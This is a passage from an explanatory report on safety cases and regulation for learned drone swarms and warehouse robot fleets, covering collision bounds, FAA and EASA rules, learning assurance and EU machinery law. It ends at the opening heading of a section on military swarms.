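| Top claim | Fewer than one flight in 1,000 has a collision between drones | The rows below | The team has identified every important way for drones to collide |
| Barrier filter | Drones get too close in at most 2.8% of flights | A proof for the motion model, plus about 110 flights without a breach | Braking, delay and position errors stay within the limits used in the proof |
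| Monitor | When two drones get too close, braking prevents a collision at least 99% of the time | About 300 successful stops from forced approaches | Whatever misled the filter does not also mislead the monitor |
| Flight tests | The tests represent the surveys | Flights on many days, with logs of wind and message loss | The trials are independent and the software has not changed |

A collision requires both a breach of the filter's margin and a failure of the backup. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) turns this into a limit for any number of robots:

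chance of a collision ≤ (1 − p_B) · Σ ρ_ij

Here ρ_ij is the chance that robots i and j breach the margin, and p_B is the chance that the backup then saves them. If each of the 28 pairs has a 0.1% chance of a breach, the sum is 2.8%, and a backup that works 99% of the time lowers the limit to 0.028%, or about one flight in 3,600.

Splitting the claim in this way saves a lot of testing. Showing a collision rate of 0.028% directly would take about 10,700 clean flights, compared with 110 flights and 300 forced stops. (Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence instead of 95%.)

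The saving depends on the monitor's assumption. p_B is the chance of recovery after a real breach, which may be much lower than in a rehearsed approach with good GPS. If a GPS error causes the breach and also keeps the monitor from detecting it, the backup is useless. In the worst case, if every breach has such a cause, the limit returns to 2.8%, or one flight in 36. The formula also assumes that both drones in a pair start their backups, but when radios lose 40% of messages, one of them may not.

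The case must therefore include an allowance for shared faults. The target is 0.1% and independent failures account for 0.028%, so shared faults can cause collisions in at most 0.072% of flights, about one in 1,400. Showing this by flight tests alone would take about 4,200 collision-free flights. The team could instead leave GPS receivers at known points in the field for several weeks and count the large errors, or give the monitor a different sensor, such as radios that measure the distance between drones directly. Without the written argument, the team might have spent its money on more routine flights, which would have done little to strengthen the weakest part of the case.

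### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of successful flights must be safe.

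Defenders reply that engineers have this bias whether or not they write a safety case, and that a written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer, not abolishing them. Some newer methods require the writers to list whatever could defeat each claim, as in the last column of the table, and to address each item.

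The worked example by Imrie and colleagues lends some support to both sides. A simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the team sent the vehicle back for more work.

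But the verification team also ran 500 random trials of its own and accepted the results too easily. The vehicle succeeded in 60.8% of the trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 65%. It spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones, but the requirement set a limit for every mission, and many missions could have exceeded that limit without the average showing it.

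## What do aviation authorities require?

For drones, the aviation authority is usually the outside body that must accept the safety evidence. Authorities regulate drone swarms through two sets of rules. Operating rules determine how many drones a person or company may fly, where, and over whom. Design rules determine what evidence the aircraft and its software need. A swarm with a learned policy falls under both, but the operating rules contain little about learned software, and the design rules mostly cover one aircraft at a time.

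### One pilot per drone in the United States

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016; official eCFR text as of June 10, 2026) prohibits anyone from flying, commanding, or serving as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. A swarm of eight therefore needs eight pilots unless the operator has a waiver.

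The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants waivers to applicants who show that they can fly safely by other means. On its *Part 107 Waivers* page, updated on June 22, 2026, the FAA asks applicants to identify the risks and explain how they will reduce them. It also asks how the drones will stay inside the planned area, whether they have a termination switch and how much training the crew will have. The general questions on the page do not cover how the flight software was developed. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days and rejects applications that fail to identify hazards.

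Early waivers for flying several drones covered one type of aircraft at one site. AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019) reports that a GE Aviation company received a waiver that year for any type of small drone at any Part 107 location in the country. Users had to meet an FAA-approved checklist for the aircraft and the site.

Part 107 also bans flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard, and the FAA does not list this rule among those that applicants can ask it to waive. The drones in the LiDAR-guided swarm described earlier flew about 1.5 metres from their neighbours. A US operator of such a swarm would presumably have to show that this spacing is not a hazard, which raises the earlier questions about proofs, margins and test records again.

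### Part 108 and flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 also requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, generally below 400 feet. It reopened the comment period on January 28, 2026, with the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, to gather more views on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's contents were not yet public.

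*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on December 3, 2026, four days before the legal deadline. Everything below therefore describes the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would answer for overall safety, and flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The number of drones would be subject to three separate limits:

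- **Fleet size.** Lower-risk operators would need only a permit, which caps the fleet for most uses. The cap for demonstrations is 50 aircraft, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Larger fleets would need a certificate, which involves a fuller review and a safety management system.
- **Workload.** A company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, as Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains.
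- **Simultaneous flight.** The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that the agency would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

The workload limit depends heavily on whether the drones share faults. Suppose a coordinator watches 20 drones and each needs help on 1% of flights. If the drones fail independently, three or more need help at once on only about one flight in 1,000. If they run the same policy and always fail together, all 20 need help at once on one flight in 100. A coordinator who can cope with 20 separate delivery drones may therefore be unable to cope with a swarm of 20.

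Manufacturers would test drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts, instead of needing a traditional airworthiness certificate for them. The treatment of learned software would therefore depend largely on those standards. Operators would also report each drone's flight hours, losses of control and certain malfunctions. These reports would greatly help assessors, because swarm testers currently have few such records.

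The proposal drew over 3,000 comments. Operators' complaints included the lack of a manual control option and the end of new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The lack of manual control matters less for swarms, since one person cannot fly eight drones by hand. Ending new waivers could hurt small teams that use them to try out new designs.

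By contrast, Daleo reported in *FLYING* magazine that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association feared the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. Drones would have to give way to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast it would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. A swarm would need a joint plan for giving way, since drones that each dodge the same helicopter separately may hit one another.

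### How Europe matches the evidence to the risk

European rules for medium-risk flights have no general equivalent of the one-pilot limit. Instead, the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the current version, SORA 2.5, on September 29, 2025, and national authorities have phased it in. Civil Aviation Authority Norway allowed new applications under the previous version until March 31, 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some based on the previous version may run into 2028.

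EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the targets behind the method. Drones should cause fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. They should have fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control does this. The ten-million-hour target used as an illustration in the previous section is therefore realistic, although SORA applies it to collisions with crewed aircraft.

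The method has ten steps, which fall into six stages:

1. The operator describes the flights, including the space they will use and what happens if something goes wrong.
2. The operator finds the ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute or flying when fewer people are about can lower it.
3. The operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. If the class is high enough, the drone or its crew must be able to detect such aircraft and avoid them.
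4. The two classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI.
5. The operator shows that a drone that gets out of control will not fly away into neighbouring areas. The requirements are stricter if, for example, there is an outdoor crowd within a kilometre.
6. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, training, human error and bad weather. The resulting documents form what EASA calls a comprehensive safety portfolio.

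SORA rates each protective measure by how much it reduces the risk and by how good the evidence for it is. The overall rating is the lower of the two, so an excellent parachute gets a low rating if the operator has only declared that it works. For a medium level of assurance, the operator normally has to provide the evidence, and for a high level, the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

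The SAIL also determines who looks at the aircraft's design:

| SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|
| I, II or III | The authority may accept a statement of compliance from the designer |
| IV | A design verification report from EASA |
| V or VI | A type certificate from EASA, as for a conventional aircraft |

### Taking eight drones through SORA

Suppose each of the eight survey drones in the earlier safety case is less than a metre wide and flies at up to 10 m/s, no higher than 50 metres. The field is in the countryside, in uncontrolled airspace, with no uninvolved people inside the fence. The ratings below come from the tables JARUS published with SORA 2.5 in 2024.

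The first task is to define the space. The swarm normally stays inside a "flight geography", which can be a large volume instead of a fixed route, so it suits robots that choose their own paths. Around it is a contingency volume, where a drone that has strayed must turn back or land. A drone flying at 10 m/s that starts braking half a second late and slows at 2 m/s² needs 30 metres to stop. Adding 1.5 metres for GPS error brings the margin to about 32 metres.

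A ground risk buffer lies beyond that, for drones that come down out of control. A drone that loses power at a height of 50 metres takes 3.2 seconds to fall and travels forward up to about 32 metres, ignoring wind and drag. The fence should therefore be at least 64 metres outside the area the swarm surveys. These distances are for one drone. If the first drone stops at the boundary, the ones behind it also have to stop, so a swarm needs wider spacing or more room.

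Drones of this size have a ground risk class of 1, the lowest, when they fly over a fenced area with no uninvolved people. Flying low over the countryside in uncontrolled airspace gives them air risk class b. These two classes together result in SAIL II, so the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design, and no outside expert has to examine the learned policy.

Suppose the same swarm surveys roofs in a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre. The ground risk class rises to 5 and the air risk class to c, which makes the operation SAIL IV. EASA then has to verify the design, even though the drones and their policy have not changed. The operator could avoid this by reducing the ground and air risk, for example by surveying when the streets are nearly empty.

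In its calculations, JARUS roughly equates each SAIL with an acceptable rate of loss of control, about once per 100 flight hours for SAIL II and once per 10,000 for SAIL IV. Demonstrating these rates by flight testing alone would take about 300 and 30,000 flight hours, respectively, without a loss of control. Eight drones flying together could do this in about 38 and 3,750 hours, provided that they fail independently.

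These rates show that SORA's safety target leaves out much of what matters to operators. A crash between two drones counts as two losses of control, so the survey swarm could have one such crash every 25 hours and still meet the rate for SAIL II. That may be acceptable for people outside the fence, but few operators would tolerate so many crashes.

In the town example, one loss of control per 10,000 hours is compatible with one death per million hours only if no more than about one loss in 100 kills somebody. If a shared fault brings down all eight drones and the operator records it as a single loss of control, the expected number of deaths per event could be eight times as high. Recording eight losses would solve this, but the ground risk class still depends on a drone's size and speed, not on how many are flying.

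The target is also per flight hour. A show with 500 drones adds up to 500 flight hours every hour, so drones that exactly met the ground target would kill one person per 2,000 hours of shows on average. More flying means more accidents for crewed aircraft too, but 500 of them rarely fly over one town at the same time.

For swarms of drones that fly relative to one another, such as in light shows, EASA recommends examining common-mode failures and adapting SORA in consultation with the authority. It leaves collisions between drones to future revisions of SORA. Meanwhile, it expects operators of several drones to have a strategy for keeping them apart, but does not specify how good that strategy must be.

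### When a swarm counts as one operation

SORA can cover several simultaneous flights in one assessment. U-space is a European system of designated airspace in which certified companies provide digital services such as flight tracking and conflict resolution. Its rules similarly treat a swarm as a "single coordinated operation", according to an undated trade article, Drones' *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*. If the swarm moves from one service provider to another, the whole group must transfer without a break in control or tracking.

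Treating a swarm as one operation makes sense for managing traffic because the service can keep other traffic away from the group without treating every close pair within it as a conflict. A swarm of eight has 28 pairs of drones, most of them close on purpose. The operator presumably still has to keep the drones within the swarm apart.

The arrangement is less clear when the group breaks up. If three of the eight drones lose sight of the others and fly behind a building, the service may need to treat them as separate traffic. According to the article, current rules do not specifically regulate manoeuvres such as retrieving a drone that has strayed from the formation. An operator can include such a manoeuvre as a voluntary protective measure.

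China's interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 1, 2024, treat swarms as a separate kind of operation, which European rules largely do not. They define swarm flight as one system operating several drones in parallel, physically close together, for the same task. Operators must apply for permission even in airspace where small drones can otherwise fly without it, but this requirement does not establish what evidence is sufficient for approval. The UK introduced its own version of SORA in April 2025.

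### Learning assurance and its W-shaped process

Approval of learned software has developed separately. EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended this to a W in 2020, because a trained network needs two rounds of verification:

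1. The team writes requirements for the learned component and states its operating conditions.
2. It collects data and checks that they cover those conditions.
3. It chooses a type of network and trains it.
4. It verifies the trained network on data kept out of training. This completes the first half of the W.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's own computer.
6. It verifies the converted network, installs it in the system and tests it against the original requirements.

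The second round of checks matters for small drones because engineers often store a network's weights at lower precision to save memory. The resulting network may give slightly different commands from the one they tested on a large computer.

The second step is awkward for swarm policies, which learn by trial and error and have no fixed dataset. The LiDAR-guided policy, for example, produced its own training data in simulation. Checking those data means checking the simulator, including its delays, sensor noise and lack of downwash. It also means checking the situations the policy encountered, which changed as it learned.

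EASA's main guidance document on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also covers only the first two of EASA's three levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. A policy that picks a new velocity several times a second, too fast for a person to check each choice, probably belongs in Level 3. Most of the controllers described in earlier sections therefore fall outside the guidance, both because they use reinforcement learning and because they are probably Level 3.

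EASA started turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, partly to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation. The consultation ran until February 2026. The proposal also covered only Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one to apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

### Software that has learned and software that is still learning

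The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess learned AI like other software. Nobody can approve every version of learning AI in advance, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA expects that this could require new regulations, with constant monitoring or repeated certification.

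Almost all the swarm policies described so far are learned AI in this sense, because their developers freeze the weights before flight. An operator may retrain a policy on data recorded in service, but each new version needs its own assurance. If that takes a month, the operator cannot safely release a new version every week.

The FAA believes that its existing regulations are probably adequate for learned AI because they specify results rather than methods. An aircraft designer must show that a system does its job and that its failures are acceptably rare or harmless. The guidance on how to show this is a problem for learned AI because, as the first section explained, nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft.

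How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. Airborne software has a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic consequences down to E for none. The roadmap suggests that Level D may be enough for functions on small drones whose failure could cause a loss of control. The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, does not require detailed low-level requirements at Level D, so the broken chain of traceability is much less of an obstacle. Learned controllers could therefore be easiest to approve on small drones.

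A Level D rating looks harder to justify for a swarm, though. Losing control of one small drone may have minor consequences, but if one error in a shared network can bring down 500 drones near a crowd, the assessment should consider the harm all 500 could cause together.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also been writing an industry standard for learned software since 2019. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. The drafters planned to limit the first edition to networks trained offline by supervised learning. That would suit a camera system that detects other aircraft, but most learned swarm policies would again be left to a later edition.

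The report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the state of the field. It reviewed current verification methods, runtime assurance, and plans for handling failures. It recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The research ended in September 2024, so the report does not cover EASA's proposal or recent progress in verification tools.

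### Swarm behaviour falls between the two

Both sets of rules apply mainly when someone assesses a drone's design. In Europe, EASA verifies or certifies the design at SAIL IV and above, and can ask how the team trained its network. At lower levels, an operator can get permission to fly a swarm with learned controllers without anyone applying learning assurance. None of SORA's ten steps is specifically about learned software.

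This is reasonable for the fenced field, where the fence and the buffer protect people however badly the policy performs. But even when both sets of rules apply, they can miss problems that arise only in a group:

| Issue | Rules on operations | Guidance on learned software |
|---|---|---|
| Shared faults | SORA recommends examining them; the authority decides what is enough | Concentrates on the component and its aircraft |
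| Collisions within the swarm | SORA expects a strategy for avoiding them but sets no target | Covered only if the designer writes a requirement |
| Emergent behaviour | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| More drones in the swarm | Case by case, with fleet and workload limits proposed in the US | Covered only if the stated operating conditions include it |
| Retrained policy | No specific test for a swarm | The FAA expects every version to go through assurance |

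Swarm size is probably the easiest of these to overlook. The LiDAR-guided policy failed far more often with ten followers than with four, using the same weights. Someone assessing the software could correctly conclude that it had not changed, while someone assessing the operation might see six more drones of an approved type, each with the same ground risk class. The operator's permission should therefore repeat the maximum number and density of drones given in the software's operating conditions.

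Updates can create the same gap. The old and new policies may each have passed every test, but only in swarms where all the drones ran the same version. A simple rule could ban mixed versions in the air unless the operator has tested the combination.

Case-by-case judgement can still lead to good decisions. An experienced inspector can ask for tests with failed radios or with the maximum number of drones, and can accept a method such as AERoS, which covers emergent behaviour directly. But two inspectors may ask for different evidence, and a developer won't know in advance what to collect. The article in *Drones* describes European swarm approvals as essentially up to each authority. It adds that this gives operators a lot of flexibility, since SORA prescribes no particular safety architecture.

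### Is the gradual approach too slow?

The FAA argues that there is not enough experience to write one set of rules for all kinds of AI. The applications and methods differ so much that a single guideline on evidence "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate". It prefers to work through individual projects, starting with lower-risk ones, and use what it learns to write general criteria. It also worries that strict early rules would make low-risk projects too expensive, which would prevent anyone from getting that experience.

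Companies complain about the uncertainty this creates. An FAA advisory committee asked for the roadmap in 2022 because the industry had no clear direction, and the roadmap describes uncertainty about acceptable methods as a barrier to the market. A company can spend years collecting evidence for a learned controller and then find that the authority wanted something else. Large manufacturers can afford to negotiate a method with the FAA for each project, but a small drone company may not be able to.

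The FAA's case for starting with small drones is convincing. Their operators can keep people away while they build up flight hours, and a crash usually costs much less than one involving a passenger aircraft. But the approach depends on collecting relevant experience. Regulators will learn very little about a swarm of 50 from a thousand flights by single drones, or about a learned policy from a light show that follows a programmed script. Authorities could ask for logs of close approaches, lost messages and handovers to backups whenever they approve a swarm. Those records would cost far less than a new certification process, and regulators will need them to write any rule with numerical requirements.

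## How are ground robot fleets kept safe, and under which rules?

Ground robot fleets already provide the kind of operating experience that aviation regulators lack for drone swarms. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. Ground robots are also easier to stop in an emergency than drones, because a cart that cuts its motors and applies its brakes stays where it is. Warehouses can therefore use learned controllers to direct robot traffic and rely on much simpler equipment to protect people.

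### Three layers in a warehouse

A typical warehouse divides the work like this:

1. A fleet manager assigns jobs and routes. It reserves stretches of floor so that no two robots have the same stretch at once.
2. Each robot chooses its own speed and steering along its reserved route.
3. A certified laser scanner on the robot watches the floor ahead. If a person enters its field, the robot brakes, whatever the other two layers command.

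This is a simple form of runtime assurance, with the scanner as the monitor and braking as the backup.

The scanner's range must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance. A truck that drives at 2 m/s, reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at 1 m/s² stops in 2.5 metres, so a scanner field of 3 metres is enough. At 3 m/s it needs 5.25 metres, so the safety layer must also enforce the speed limit. If a wet floor halves the braking, the truck needs 4.5 metres even at 2 m/s, and it would hit a person detected 3 metres away at about 1.2 m/s.

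These figures don't depend on how the route was planned. If a learned router makes a serious mistake, the truck will still stop for a person in its path. But the router affects how often the brake has to work, and no backup works every time. A new router that sends twice as many trucks through areas where people work would roughly double the number of failed stops.

### What the brake cannot fix

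A robot that stops in front of an emergency exit blocks it, so braking does not prevent this hazard. The safest remedy is to remove the floor near exits from the map of permitted routes. Giving a learned router the no-go zone as an input is less safe, because the network may still output a route through it.

A robot can drop its load even when it works correctly, and a hard stop may throw the load off. Stopping the fleet during a fire leaves the burning robot where it is, perhaps under a shelf of stock, and may leave other robots blocking the aisle that firefighters need. The fire plan may therefore have to move some robots before it stops them.

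Many fleets work in zones that people may not enter, where a gate that stops the robots when it opens can be used in place of the scanner. Suppose the robots in the example need half a second to detect the signal and two seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. If the nearest robot lane is less than 4 metres from the gate, the gate has to stay locked until the robots have stopped. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires such a lock wherever someone could reach the danger before it has ended.

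The gate's signal may also get lost, so the robots can stop whenever a regular "all clear" message fails to arrive. The outdoor drones described earlier lost too many messages to use this rule. Warehouse radios usually lose fewer, and a false alarm only delays the robots.

### What Amazon's DeepFleet predicts

DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on records of its warehouse traffic. The networks take in the robots' recent positions, headings, goals and loads, and predict their next actions, such as driving forward, turning, waiting or picking up a shelf (*DeepFleet*, 2025). Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast.

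The networks differ mainly in what they look at. The robot-centric model sees one robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours. The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of connected locations. The robot-floor model combines a robot's history with a view of the whole floor, and the image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel. Amazon tested 60-second forecasts on seven days of traffic from seven floors, which it had kept out of training:

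| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. If the real robots lost 20%, an error of 3.4% would mean the best model forecast 19.3% or 20.7%, which is accurate enough to plan around. But even after the test shifts the timing of each forecast to give the best match, the model's position errors are far too large to predict whether two particular robots will meet, as avoiding collisions requires.

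It is less clear how much DeepFleet controls. Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate robots across its network and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, a figure that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported as an estimate. The research paper, published a month later, tests forecasts and describes congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications that the models could support. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes DeepFleet as a traffic management system that coordinates thousands of robots. Amazon may well have moved from forecasting to control, but the paper does not test the 10% figure.

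The paper also reports no collisions, emergency stops or injuries. Its simulated robots cannot collide, because fixed rules settle every conflict. With the robot-centric model, a robot must reserve locations before moving through them, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one. With the graph-floor model, the robot with the more confident prediction moves and the other stays put. Even random predictions would produce no collisions under these rules, so a more useful measure would be how often the rules rejected a predicted move.

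Amazon would need other evidence before letting such a network choose routes. The robot-centric model learned to imitate past traffic, including its jams, and its training did not reward better routes. A network that controlled the robots would also change the traffic, which could make its forecasts less accurate. The image-floor model's speed is another reason to keep the scanner separate. The paper describes the model as fast enough for one to five control decisions a second, and a truck moving at 2 m/s travels between 40 centimetres and 2 metres between decisions.

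### How a learned path finder avoids collisions

Making robots wait until a reserved location is free prevents collisions but can cause deadlock. If four robots are at the corners of a square and each must move to the next one's corner, all four wait forever because every corner is occupied.

Learned path finders often use a better rule, called priority inheritance with backtracking. One example is SSIL, from *Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), which *DeepFleet* lists among the leading combinations of search and learning. A network trained by imitation scores each robot's possible moves, and the rule turns those scores into moves that do not conflict:

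1. The robot with the highest priority asks for the location it prefers.
2. If another robot is there and has not yet chosen a move, that robot inherits the priority and has to choose next. The two may not simply swap places.
3. If the second robot finds somewhere to go, both moves stand. Otherwise the first robot tries its next preference, and stays put if nothing works.

In the square, each robot requests the place of the next one, and the fourth requests the first one's place, so all four move at once.

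The rule guarantees that no two robots choose the same location, however bad the network is, but it does not guarantee progress, because the network may rank moves away from the goal highest. The guarantee assumes that all the robots move in sync, so if one robot's wheels slip, the robot behind may drive into it. A fleet manager can keep each location reserved until the robot there has left, but then the four robots in the square are stuck again.

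### Standards for driverless trucks

The main international standard is ISO 3691-4. According to the final draft of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), it covers driverless trucks, including those that manufacturers call autonomous mobile robots. It also covers their control system, even if separate from the truck, and so includes a fleet management system. One annex sets requirements for preparing the areas where the trucks work.

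ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute, lists some of the main requirements:

- The brakes must come on if the power fails or if the truck loses control of its speed or steering.
- The truck must be able to stop within the range of its person detection, taking account of speed, load, slope and floor.
- A truck that exceeds its rated speed must stop.
- The load must stay in place, even during an emergency stop.

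These requirements concern the truck's behaviour, so they apply equally whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network chose the route.

The United States has its own standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Its first part is for manufacturers, and its second is for the companies that install robots at a site. The standard also covers robot arms on moving bases. An arm can reach beyond its base, which adds a hazard that a scanner near the floor may miss.

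### The EU Machinery Regulation and learned safety components

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but the EU's Machinery Regulation is binding. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces the directive that the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 was written to support. A robot that complies with that edition may therefore not meet the regulation's new requirements on machine learning.

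For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and other obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving orders. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.

The risk assessment must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole. Abeywickrama and colleagues criticized existing robot standards for covering only individual robots. This clause could help fix that, but it gives no method for assessing a fleet whose traffic patterns nobody designed.

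The regulation is stricter when the safety layer uses learning. A third party has to assess the conformity of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, this assessment covers only that system, not the whole machine.

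Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. Their control systems must be able to record data on safety decisions made by software and keep it for a year after collection. A machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A camera-based neural network that keeps learning in service clearly qualifies. A network with frozen weights is harder to classify, because its behaviour evolved only during training. The passage on risk assessment refers to evolution after the machine goes on sale, which favours the narrower reading that excludes frozen networks. But a manufacturer that relies on this reading takes a legal risk, and an outside assessment of a network that detects people seems worthwhile under either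 reading.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These duties now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists directly, such as some biometric systems, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

The amendment also stops most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes.

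This leaves a gap of about 18 months. A learned person detector has to meet the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements from January 2027, but the additional requirements based on the AI Act, such as those on training data quality, may not apply until August 2028.

The amended Act also clarifies which components count. AI used only to optimise performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks is one. Applied to a warehouse, this probably gives the following results:

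| Learned component | Other protection | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Router that shortens travel times | Fixed map, reservations, scanner and brake | No |
| Router that alone keeps exits clear | None | Yes |
| Camera network that triggers the brake | None | Yes |
| Camera network that slows the truck near people | Independent scanner and brake | Yes, because its purpose is to reduce risk |

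The two routers could be the same network with the same weights, and their legal status would still differ, because one warehouse uses a fixed map to keep robots away from exits and the other relies on the network to do this. Companies that want to use learning in routing therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the other layers independent.

### Drones and robots in public places

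The top layer works fairly well for drones. A central planner can reserve blocks of airspace much as a fleet manager reserves floor space, provided the drones fly far enough apart. The bottom layer does not work as well, because a truck's brakes can come on when the power fails, but a drone without power falls. Hovering is only a temporary safe state, since it needs working motors, a good position estimate and enough battery. A drone also has to detect obstacles in every direction, while a truck mainly has to check the floor along its path.

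Ground robots and drones differ most when a whole fleet fails together. If a warehouse loses its network, a thousand trucks can stop and wait. Drones have to land, and the Melbourne light show described earlier lost most of its drones that way. For drones, the closest equivalent to the scanner and brake is probably protection on the ground, such as the fence and buffer in the earlier survey example. The EU's Machinery Regulation largely excludes aircraft. For aviation, the amended AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components.

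Pavement robots can stop, as warehouse trucks can, but their surroundings are much less predictable. ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of public zones or public roads, and it refers to a separate standard, ISO 13482, for public zones. SupplyChain360's *Amazon Surpasses One Million Robots In Fulfillment Network* describes Amazon's Proteus robot as able to work safely in spaces shared with people, but Proteus has the advantage of a prepared floor and trained staff. A pavement robot has to deal with kerbs, ice, dogs and children, and its operator cannot require passers-by to be trained.

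Stopping can also be dangerous in public, because a robot that halts on a pedestrian crossing or in front of a wheelchair user may create a hazard that it would not in an aisle. The Machinery Regulation allows a remote supervisor to move an autonomous machine to a safe position, but only when the supervisor can see its surroundings, directly or by camera. Where this supervision is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate without it. If the mobile network fails, an entire delivery fleet might therefore have to stop wherever it is, with nobody able to move the robots remotely. Each robot would need to be able to clear a crossing by itself before it stops, and the safety layer would have to include that manoeuvre.

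## What assurance do armed forces require of swarms?

Armed forces want swarms that work without a fence, a clear radio channel or a safe place to stop, even while an opponent tries to make them fail. Published military rules call for realistic tests, legal review and sometimes approval by senior officials. In the United States, the strictest requirements depend on whether a person or the system selects the targets, not on whether the flight software is learned.

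### When the US directive applies

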